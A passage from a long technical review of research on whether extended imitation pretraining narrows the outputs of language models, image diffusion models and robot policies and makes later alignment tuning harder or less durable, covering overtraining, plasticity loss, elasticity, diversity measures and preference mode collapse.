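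The narrowing is also greater when the model writes as the assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's next-token predictions. After post-training, the median was 0.02 nats (natural-log units) on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Those texts differ in many ways, so they also showed the model identical answers in different formats. Entropy was lower when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and lowest when the model had written that answer itself. The base model's entropy hardly differed between these cases. A tuned model can evidently still spread its predictions widely on other text.

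The chat format also reduces variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers between conversation turns make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high sampling temperatures.

A suppressed answer is much less of an obstacle to later alignment than an erased one, because a prompt can still draw it out and reinforcement learning can then reward it. None of these experiments tried this on contested questions. For mathematics and code, though, *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the PRISM dataset, gives a model a control that steers it toward different correct solutions. Such a model's attempts stayed varied during reinforcement learning, while those of a model that started from ordinary supervised finetuning became repetitive.

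## Whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to change

Long imitation training could make a model harder to tune even if the model keeps its whole range of behaviors. Researchers have reported three different problems of this kind in language models, called catastrophic overtraining, loss of plasticity and elasticity. Some robot checkpoints also tune worse after long training.

### Forgetting, resistance and return

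Suppose a developer has two base models, one of which has read much more text than the other, and tunes both to give balanced answers. The longer-trained model could turn out worse in three ways:

- Forgetting: it learns to give balanced answers but loses more of its other abilities, such as arithmetic.
- Resistance: after the same amount of tuning, it gives balanced answers less often.
- Return: it gives balanced answers at first, but goes back to one-sided ones sooner when someone later tunes it for another purpose.

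Resistance most directly affects the range of reachable behavior, though more tuning might overcome it. With forgetting, a developer can still get the balanced answer but may be unable to combine it with the model's old skills. Return happens only after a model has reached the behavior, so it affects how long alignment lasts.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, finetuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same data. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after finetuning on a set of assistant conversations, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, the later checkpoint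 did about as well as one trained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this decline catastrophic overtraining.

The lower score on instructions is a sign of resistance, since the finetuning was meant to teach the model to follow instructions. The lower score on science questions reflects forgetting. When the researchers instead finetuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about pictures, longer pretraining kept improving its results on that task, and only some of its other abilities got worse.

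The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 per parameter. If the ratio of tokens to parameters determined the onset, a 7-billion-parameter model would start to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens. The evidence of a decline in full-scale pretraining comes from one small model, and the losses were a few percent.

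### Why a better model can be more fragile

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single training run, during which the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) fell, so later checkpoints had been trained on more text and ended at a lower learning rate. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

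They then added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more text. At first, longer pretraining improved the base model faster than it increased this damage, so the noisy model improved too. Later, the damage grew faster than the base model improved, and the noisy model got worse. With more noise, this turning point came earlier.

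A simple network with two layers and no nonlinear steps shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ². But the network needs larger weights to represent the feature, and noise in one layer passes through the weights of the other. In the idealized case, learning the feature changes the error of the noisy network by

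2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 then lowers the error by 3, and one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5, but one of strength 0.25 raises it by about 0.06. The last feature makes the undisturbed network better and the noisy one worse.

The same theory also gives a reason to doubt the argument about scale. In the idealized network, finetuning can adjust only the features that pretraining has already learned, because the others stay at zero. Longer pretraining therefore gives finetuning more features to adjust, though it also makes each adjustment more damaging.

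Finetuning on real data produced a similar pattern. Springer and colleagues finetuned the 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, including mathematics, code and sentiment classification, using the learning rate that worked best for each task. With enough pretraining, the finetuned models got worse at predicting web text for four of the six tasks, and at the finetuning task itself for only two. A lower learning rate could delay the forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well.

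### Data volume or the training schedule

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace the forgetting to the falling learning rate. Their explanation depends on loss sharpness, or how much a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. Sharpness is a property of the weights, so it does not indicate how well the model covers good answers.

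Suppose the error near a weight's best value is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ. An update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the update overshoots and lands farther away than it started. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore keeps training out of regions with curvature above 200, while a rate of 0.001 lets it settle in regions with curvature up to 2,000. Nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule, since their training uses more complicated updates, but several measurements fit it.

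Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even as the models trained on more text, and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after finetuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, but note that their evidence is correlational.

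The learning rate during finetuning has the opposite effect. In four models with about a billion parameters each, Rofin and colleagues compared finetuning runs that had reached the same training loss and found that those with higher learning rates had forgotten more. Doubling the size of an update roughly doubled how far the model's internal features moved but less than doubled the progress on the new task.

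Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, put the two influences into one approximate formula:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · s² · κ

Here, s is the distance that finetuning moves the weights, and κ is the curvature in that direction. In tests, the formula usually overestimated forgetting, so it works as a rough upper limit. A developer can reduce forgetting by moving the weights less, which limits what the model learns, or by starting from a base model in a flatter region.

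Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization to get flatter base models. This method applies a small change to the weights meant to raise the loss, then calculates the update from the changed weights. This favors regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, then finetuned them on code until they reached the same loss on the new task. Pretraining loss rose by 0.5 for the ordinary model and 0.1 for the sharpness-aware model.

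Sharpness-aware training roughly doubles the compute required, but using it only at the end of training preserved much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it this way on another 50 billion. Compared with standard training, this reduced forgetting by 31% after finetuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% on another and 35% on general instructions, but did not reduce it after finetuning on music. Compressing the weights to 4 bits, which involves no new learning, also did 40% less damage.

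Simpler changes to the learning rate schedule also reduced forgetting. Raising the peak rate helped, even when it made the base model worse, and so did shortening the period over which the rate declined. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

A developer could also keep the learning rate from declining at all. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that base models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained this way were worse at predicting text but slightly better after finetuning. The advantage persisted when the smaller model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Models trained with a falling rate were two to three times as sharp. Across seven schedules, sharper base models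 tended to do worse after finetuning (correlation −0.709), although with so few schedules, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, is another setting that developers usually choose by its effect on the base model. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Values above the usual 0.1 gave better results after finetuning on twelve tasks, one of them about safety. In one model, trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the larger value also made the base model worse. The table compares one result from each of these three studies.

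| Study | Change to pretraining | Base model | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Constant learning rate | Loss 0.127 higher | Average score 1.1 points higher |
| Watts and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Sharpness-aware updates at the end | Average score 42.9 instead of 43.2 | 31% less forgetting (mathematics) |
| Han and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Weight decay of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | Higher loss | Better average on six reasoning tasks |

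These results show that finetuning can work better on one model than on another trained on the same amount of text, but they don't rule out harm from training on more text. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every controlled run, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. Watts and colleagues found that curvature in the direction of finetuning rose with the number of tokens, though more slowly with sharpness-aware updates.

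Even those comparisons don't fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of the learning-rate schedule. When the rate declines over a fixed share of training, a run ten times longer ends at the same rate but makes ten times as many updates near it. A cleaner test would fix the number of low-rate updates and vary only the amount of text before them. On present evidence, longer pretraining under the standard recipe makes small models more fragile, but developers can avoid much of the damage without using less data.

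Nearly all of these experiments used supervised finetuning, and Watts and colleagues did not test preference tuning or reinforcement learning. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning generally gave better results when it started from better checkpoints, but their smaller model was trained on only about 50 tokens per parameter, far below the level at which OLMo-1B declined.

### Models that learn new material more slowly

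The clearest evidence of resistance comes from models trained at a constant learning rate. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy, so the original never learned any Vietnamese.

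At first, most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster the more text they had already trained on. The largest improved by more than 1.5% on the study's measure. Eventually the trend reversed in models of every size. The two smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter. Signs of the same decline appeared when the languages were mixed throughout training, so it does not require abrupt changes of language.

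A falling learning rate cannot explain this result, because the rate stayed constant apart from a short warm-up for each language. Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer, but this time grew more slowly than model size. If that holds for much larger models, they would start losing the ability at fewer tokens per parameter than small ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model would start losing it before the 17.5 trillion tokens suggested by a fixed ratio. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 314 million parameters. The result also concerns learning a new language from billions of tokens, which is a much larger change than making a model commonly give an answer it already gives once in a hundred times.

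### The claim that larger datasets pull harder

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that scale also makes alignment less durable. They use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to keep or recover its pretrained behavior, and they derive it from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, since a text to which the model assigns probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. Training on several datasets is like compressing them all with one limited model.

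Their theorem considers three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment, and a very small one that someone adds later. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well. The theorem gives the loss on the alignment data as larger by a factor of roughly

size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

With 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, that factor is 6,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs connected end to end. The larger dataset is like the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force.

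The proof requires strong assumptions. It represents a dataset as a tree of possible texts and assumes that a model fits this tree perfectly down to a certain depth and not at all beyond it. Larger models fit the tree to a greater depth. The proof also assumes that probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory.

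The result depends on such details. If the three datasets have no texts in common, and the model assigns each text a probability equal to its share of the combined data, then adding the third dataset dilutes the other two by the same factor. Encoding a text from either one then takes the same number of extra bits, whatever their sizes. The theorem also treats the datasets as a single mixture, in which their order doesn't matter. In practice order matters a lot, which is why a small amount of finetuning at the end can change a model's behavior.

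In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues compared how easily models moved forward to a later stage of finetuning and back to an earlier one. Across three models and three datasets, the training loss was lower for moving back in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. They take this as evidence that models resist finetuning. But a model at a later stage has already been through the earlier one, and that earlier training could explain the difference even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

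They also tuned models toward positive film reviews or safe answers, and then in the opposite direction. The models tuned most in the first direction lost the effects fastest, then leveled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones changed back faster at first. To test pretraining volume, they compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoints also changed back faster.

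Both trends have other possible explanations. Larger models learn faster from most data, so they may have responded more quickly to the opposing examples for that reason. TinyLlama's 3 trillion training tokens were about three passes over roughly 1 trillion, so its later checkpoints differ mainly in repetition, not in the amount of distinct text. Like the OLMo-1B checkpoints, they also come from a single run, so a falling learning rate may have contributed. The evidence that elasticity grows with scale consists of three model sizes and three checkpoints, and it does not isolate the effect of the amount of distinct data.

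### Later tests of elasticity

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), models also changed back quickly, but they did so whether finetuning had improved or worsened their behavior. After finetuning had made a model misbehave broadly, a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misbehavior. The tendency to change back is therefore not specific to alignment training, and it can help a developer undo bad training.

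Huang and colleagues derive this tendency from the way finetuning updates work. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a model at a single choice of token is proportional to

−a · Σpᵢ² + (1 − a) · Σqⱼ²

where a is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned. The pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible tokens when the answer turns out aligned, and the qⱼ are the same for answers that turn out otherwise. A negative value pulls the model away from alignment. Suppose a is 0.9 and Σqⱼ² is 0.25. If aligned answers always begin with the same token, Σpᵢ² is 1 and the pull is −0.875. If they begin with any of four tokens equally often, Σpᵢ² is 0.25 and the pull is only −0.2.

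The size of the pretraining dataset does not appear in this formula. It depends on how narrow the model's current answers are, which developers control through the tuning data. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide mix of styles. Models tuned on the narrower sets became less safe and lost their safety faster afterwards. This happened even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety, so opposing examples cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments are consistent with the theory but do not measure the pull directly, and both the theory and the experiments cover only supervised finetuning with limited data.

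Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that harmless data can also move a model toward its pretrained state. Some ordinary training examples did this much more than others, often because they asked for very short answers from a model that had learned to give long ones. The researchers found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) between these examples and the reversal of earlier alignment training, in different parts of the network for different models. The results support the idea that models move back toward their pretrained state, but the researchers did not vary the amount of pretraining, so they did not test whether more of it strengthens the effect.

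Earlier tuning also has a lasting effect that elasticity does not explain. Huang and colleagues compared models that had returned to about the same level of behavior after different amounts of initial tuning. When they repeated that tuning, the models that had received more at first learned faster. If this holds for the question about cars, a model that has drifted back to one-sided answers would be easier to tune a second time. Likewise, a small amount of new training can revive bad behavior that a developer seems to have removed.

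## Image diffusion models

Developers also train image generators first to imitate captioned pictures and then to produce pictures people prefer. Wu and Farnia found that the generated pictures were less varied than real photographs, but they did not isolate the effect of scale. Diffusion models, which most recent image generators and some robot policies use, allow a closer test because researchers can train small ones from scratch and check whether they merely copy their training data.

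### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε

The numbers α_t and σ_t set how much image and how much noise the mixture x_t contains at noise level t. The network receives x_t and predicts the noise ε, and training reduces the average squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps. Different starting noise leads to different images.

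*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) explains why learning to denoise is enough to learn the distribution of images. Given a noisy image y, the best possible denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. The step from y to that average points toward more probable images. A network that denoises perfectly at every noise level has therefore learned the whole distribution. If a network denoises imperfectly, the size of its errors limits how far its distribution can diverge from the true one.

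Most text-to-image models also use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, ε_c, and one without it, ε_u. The program then uses

ε_u + w·(ε_c − ε_u)

With w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's contribution. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) notes that the resulting images come approximately from a distribution proportional to p(x)·p(c|x)^w, where p(c|x) is the probability of prompt c given image x.

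Suppose busy streets and car-free squares are equally common in the training pictures, but people caption the streets "a city centre" four times as often. Given that prompt, a model without guidance draws a busy street 80% of the time. At a guidance scale of w = 7.5, a common setting, the odds of a street over a square rise to 4^7.5 to 1, or about 33,000 to 1, so the car-free square almost never appears. Maximizing a reward under a KL penalty reweights outputs in the same way, with ln p(c|x) as the reward and β = 1/(w − 1). But guidance acts only during generation, so a developer can turn it back down.

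### Copying and generalization

Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss on a finite set of images would produce near-exact copies of them. Later tuning of such a model could only choose among those images, though its output might still look varied because the images differ from one another.

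Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much training data image diffusion models need before they stop copying it. They trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs, then had both networks in each pair generate images from the same starting noise. Networks trained on up to 100 photographs reproduced their training images, and those trained on 1,000 produced distorted versions of them. When each network had 100,000 photographs, the two produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble the photographs in either training set.

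More distinct data therefore reduced copying, contrary to premise 1. But agreement between the networks does not prove that they learned the whole distribution. They had the same design and their training sets came from the same collection, so both could have missed the same rare faces.

Whether a diffusion model copies its training images also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grayscale faces. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 updates, regardless of dataset size. Copying began after about 300 updates per training image, or roughly 300,000 updates for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. A larger dataset therefore gives developers much more time to stop training before copying starts.

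With 512 images per update, copying began only after about 150,000 passes over the data. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that repetition alone does not cause copying. When every update used the whole dataset, models trained on more images went through more passes before they began copying. Marion and Wu's results conflict with this. They used 16 to 128 images per update, and copying began after about the same number of passes at every batch size. The difference may come from Bonnaire and colleagues' much larger batches, but neither paper tests this.

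A larger network starts copying its training images earlier in training. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before copying began. Marion and Wu trained models with 3 to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 small color images. The larger models began copying earlier but produced better images before that point. Using more training images delayed copying and improved quality.

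Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large commercial models rarely copy their training images because the datasets are so large that training ends long before copying would begin. Dataset size does not fully prevent copying, however. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies that recovered training images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E.

### Less variety by default, more on request

An image model can avoid making copies and still produce little variety. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) compares four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, on how well images matched the prompt, how realistic they were, and how much ten images from the same prompt differed. SDXL, a newer version, matched prompts best, while the oldest version tested, 1.5, gave the most varied images for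 a single prompt. All four models were trained on about 2 billion images, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured variety one feature at a time. For each of 100 everyday things, such as cookies, they generated 600 images from prompts that left features like shape open. A second model identified the value of each feature in each image. The score is the entropy of a feature's values divided by the maximum possible entropy, so it is 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when only one appears. The table shows average scores for some of the 12 models tested, calculated for each prompt separately and over six prompts together.

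| Model | One prompt | Six prompts together |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd, medium | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| DeepFloyd, large | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| DeepFloyd, extra large | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

A score of 1 is not the ideal, because most real cookies are round. But the score falls a lot from older to newer models, and this decline fits premise 1 better than most of the evidence from base language models does.

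However, a model may still readily draw a feature on request even if it rarely draws it by default. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 930 plain prompts, such as "The dog plays in the grass", and 14,641 versions that named a feature, such as "The brown dog plays in the grass". As models grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, their images for plain prompts became less varied, but the models became better at drawing named features. A larger model might draw fewer car-free squares when asked for a city centre, but be more reliable at drawing a car-free square when asked for one.

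A model's success at producing what a prompt explicitly requests is more relevant to premise 1, because it shows what a developer can still obtain. A developer who wants more car-free squares by default could generate them with explicit prompts, then finetune the model to produce them for the plain prompt too. By this measure, larger models leave a wider range of outputs available for later tuning.

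### Size, captions, filters and guidance

Rassin and colleagues report a correlation of −0.7 between a model's size and the variety of its images, but their results suggest that size is not the main cause. Stable Diffusion 3 has 2 billion parameters and FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion, yet both score 0.47 over six prompts. The three DeepFloyd models, all from one family, differ by only 0.03. SDXL-Turbo, a faster model distilled from SDXL, scores 0.07 lower than SDXL, and Astolfi and colleagues attribute its loss of variety to the distillation method.

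Rassin and colleagues name incomplete captions as a key cause. If people caption a round cookie "cookie" and a star-shaped one "star-shaped cookie", a model that imitates them perfectly will draw round cookies whenever the prompt leaves out the shape. It does this even though it has learned about other shapes, because it has also learned that people mention those shapes in captions.

The choice of training images matters too. Teotia and colleagues studied a model whose training data they knew and found a correlation of 0.85 between the variety of features in the training images and in the images it produced by default. This supports premise 1 for narrowly selected data, though a correlation within one model does not show what a particular filter would do. Astolfi and colleagues wanted to study the effect of training data but could not, because most developers keep secret how they filter it.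 Many developers also tune their models for human preference, which may explain some of the decline in variety between model generations.

Guidance reduces variety in every generation of models. Astolfi and colleagues found that raising it usually made images more realistic and closer to the prompt, but less varied. Generating several images and keeping only those that best matched the prompt had a similar but smaller effect. Differences in guidance cannot explain the whole decline, because Astolfi and colleagues tried a range of settings for most of the models, and Teotia and colleagues used a setting of 7.5 for all of theirs in the main comparison.

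Longer prompts also make images more alike, according to *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025). Some of this similarity is desirable, because a detailed request leaves less to vary, but models also settle details that the prompt leaves open. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) traces part of the sameness to the first denoising steps, when different starting noise leads to much the same overall layout.

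Changing the model's internal activity during generation, without further training, makes its images more varied. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) does something similar in two recent models, Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, with little change in how well the images match their prompts. Much of the missing variety therefore seems to be suppressed during generation rather than lost in training.

### Preference tuning without exact probabilities

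DPO compares the probabilities that two models give to the same output. For a diffusion model, calculating them would mean adding up every sequence of denoising steps that could lead to the image. Diffusion-DPO avoids this by comparing denoising errors. Let e(x) be the tuned model's squared error in predicting the noise added to image x, minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image. With x⁺ as the preferred image and x⁻ as the rejected one, training minimizes

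−ln σ( −k·[e(x⁺) − e(x⁻)] )

where k combines β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The model is rewarded for denoising the preferred image better, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. But the loss depends only on the difference. If e(x⁺) rises by 1 and e(x⁻) rises by 3, the loss falls although the model has become worse at both.

Jiang and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to show what this can cause. Their data were points in eight separate clusters, four preferred and four rejected. A small diffusion model first learned all eight. Ideally, preference tuning would then have led the model to produce points from all four preferred clusters, but Diffusion-DPO produced uneven samples and, with longer training, also lost some of the preferred clusters. Ordinary finetuning on the preferred points kept all four.

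According to the paper, the loss lets the probabilities of preferred and rejected points fall together. But the paper's account of the measurements is contradictory, because the falling curves it describes would mean rising probabilities under its own definition. The samples still clearly show the collapse.

The remedy applies guidance to preferences. Each denoising step starts from the base model's prediction and adds w times the difference between the tuned and base models' predictions. Setting w = 0 gives the base model. With w = 3, most of the eight-cluster model's points moved to the preferred clusters without severe collapse, but the collapse returned at much larger values. Guidance helps because the base model remains part of every step and the developer can choose w after tuning.

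The method also worked on SDXL, where its images beat the untuned model's 70.3% of the time, averaged over six automatic judges and two sets of prompts. The figure for Diffusion-DPO was 65.2%. Jiang and colleagues report that the method made the images more varied too.

### Preference mode collapse

Reward finetuning generates images, has a reward model score them, and changes the generator to raise the scores. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can make a generator's images much more alike, which they call preference mode collapse. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human choices between images. They then used 3,200 prompts to measure four kinds of variety:

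- Faces: the average similarity between generated faces, according to a face-recognition network. Lower is more varied.
- Styles: how much of a collection of real paintings the generated paintings come close to, relative to a second set of real paintings.
- Layout: one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in images from the same prompt.
- Tone: the combined spread of saturation, brightness and contrast.

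The table also gives the reward model's score and the result on GenEval, a test of whether objects appear as requested. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO adapt GRPO to image generators, SRPO is another recent method, and Chen, Hu and colleagues propose D²-Align. "CLIP" means the reward also included a measure of how well the image matches its prompt.

| Model | Reward score | Faces (lower is better) | Styles | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
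|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

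Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward and lost the most variety, including three quarters of its coverage of styles. The prompts for faces, styles and tone named what the image should show, such as a Rococo painting or dim lighting, so the tuned model was following explicit requests less well than it had before tuning. That is a more serious loss than narrower defaults, because users can no longer get the missing images by asking for them.

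When 20 human evaluators picked the model that best showed the requested variety of tone, they chose the untuned model 26.7% of the time and the model tuned with Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time.

Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a bias in the reward model, which favors smooth, glossy images even when people would not. As with the list and the dialogue about cars, a small but consistent difference in reward can eliminate a good alternative when the penalty for change is weak. The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the reward model's prompt lowered its score for glossy images. D²-Align learns a similar correction automatically, as a direction in the reward model's representation of the prompt, and then tunes the generator with the corrected reward.

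D²-Align and Flow-GRPO with CLIP reached the same reward score, 0.343, but D²-Align's images were more varied than Flow-GRPO's, and slightly more varied than the untuned model's, on all four measures. Optimizing the reward less is therefore unlikely to explain D²-Align's variety, though it may partly explain SRPO's, since SRPO's reward score fell. These results suggest that preference tuning doesn't have to narrow an image generator's range, and that its effect depends heavily on what the reward favors.

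### Counts, lettering and rare combinations

It would count against Premise 2 if reward tuning let a model draw things that its base model almost never could. Exact counts, readable text and unusual combinations of objects are good candidates for such things. According to *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), prompts that require exact counts, legible text or several features at once are among those that best separate current models.

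The GenEval scores show no such gain. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested eight tuned versions of FLUX.1-dev, and none matched the untuned model's 0.663. However, the rewards measured general appeal, in some cases together with overall match to the prompt. None specifically rewarded a correct count, so the result is weak evidence about what such a reward could achieve.

Even a large gain would have to persist with many attempts per prompt, because the base model might already draw the right number of objects in a small share of its images.

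A model may also fail to draw something on request even though it is able to draw it. Teotia and colleagues found features, such as a closed refrigerator, that models often drew by default but rarely drew when a prompt named them. The models had not connected the words with the picture. A reward for following the prompt could strengthen that connection without teaching the model to draw anything new.

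### Where the comparison with language fails

Researchers can compute the exact probability that a language model assigns to any text, so they can check how likely a base model would be to produce a tuned model's answer. The method behind Diffusion-DPO gives only a bound on the probability of a finished image, calculated from denoising errors. Researchers therefore compare finished images by their features, and their findings depend on which features they choose.

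Researchers usually measure the variety of an image model's output with guidance on, which sharpens the distribution the model samples from. Wu and Farnia sampled language models without comparable sharpening and still found a shortfall in variety. If a guided image model draws the same busy street every time, the guidance setting may be part of the cause, and imitation training may have left the model able to draw many other streets.

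The amounts of repetition also differ greatly. Bonnaire and colleagues needed about 150,000 passes to make a small network copy tiny images, while the Olmo 3 schedule repeats even its best text only seven times. Both kinds of model can overfit, but knowing how many passes are safe for one is almost no help in predicting how many are safe for the other.

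## Robot policies trained from demonstrations

Robot policies are trained for far more passes over their data than language models are, because demonstrations are expensive and the datasets are small. A common experiment trains a policy for hundreds of passes on a few hundred recordings of a person steering a robot arm through one task. Researchers can train such policies from scratch in simulation, vary the number of demonstrations and the number of passes separately, and tune every version in the same way. That makes robotics the most direct test of the argument about scale. The tuning aims only at completing a task, though, so the results concern which behaviors remain available after imitation, not human values.

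Most of these policies are diffusion models. They take camera images and the arm's position as input and turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. Because the noise differs each time, a policy can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next from the same starting position.

Sun and colleagues use this to measure closed-loop pass@k, where "closed-loop" means that the policy sees the results of its movements and reacts to them. They place the objects in a fixed starting position, let the policy try k times with a reset after each attempt, and record whether at least one attempt succeeded. They average the results over 500 starting positions, so pass@k at large k shows the share of positions from which the policy can still succeed.

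### More passes over the same demonstrations

Sun and colleagues used two simulated settings. In MimicGen, they trained a separate policy from scratch for each of five tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task and up to 800 passes over the data. In RoboCasa, they trained π0.5, a large model that also takes instructions in words, on 65 household tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In both settings, pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k. In one assembly task, pass@1 rose from 0.299 to 0.328 between the 400th and 800th passes, while pass@10 fell from 0.639 to 0.591.

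The researchers ran the policy 32 times from each starting position on a task called Threading. The number of positions from which it never succeeded fell early in training but rose again later, even as the number from which it usually succeeded grew.

The movements also became more alike. At four moments in a task that involves clearing away a mug, the researchers drew 64 movements from the policy after 50 training passes and another 64 after 800. The later movements were closer to the demonstrator's on average, but the closest of the 64 was farther away in all four cases. This fits premise 1 in its literal sense, because more imitation of the same examples narrowed the set of movements, and the lost movements included the best ones.

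### The cost to later tuning

To find out whether this loss matters, Sun and colleagues compared the final checkpoint of a training run with an earlier one that had a similar pass@1 but a higher pass@k at large k. In one test, both checkpoints attempted the task the same number of times. The researchers added the successful attempts to the original demonstrations and trained a new policy on the combined set.

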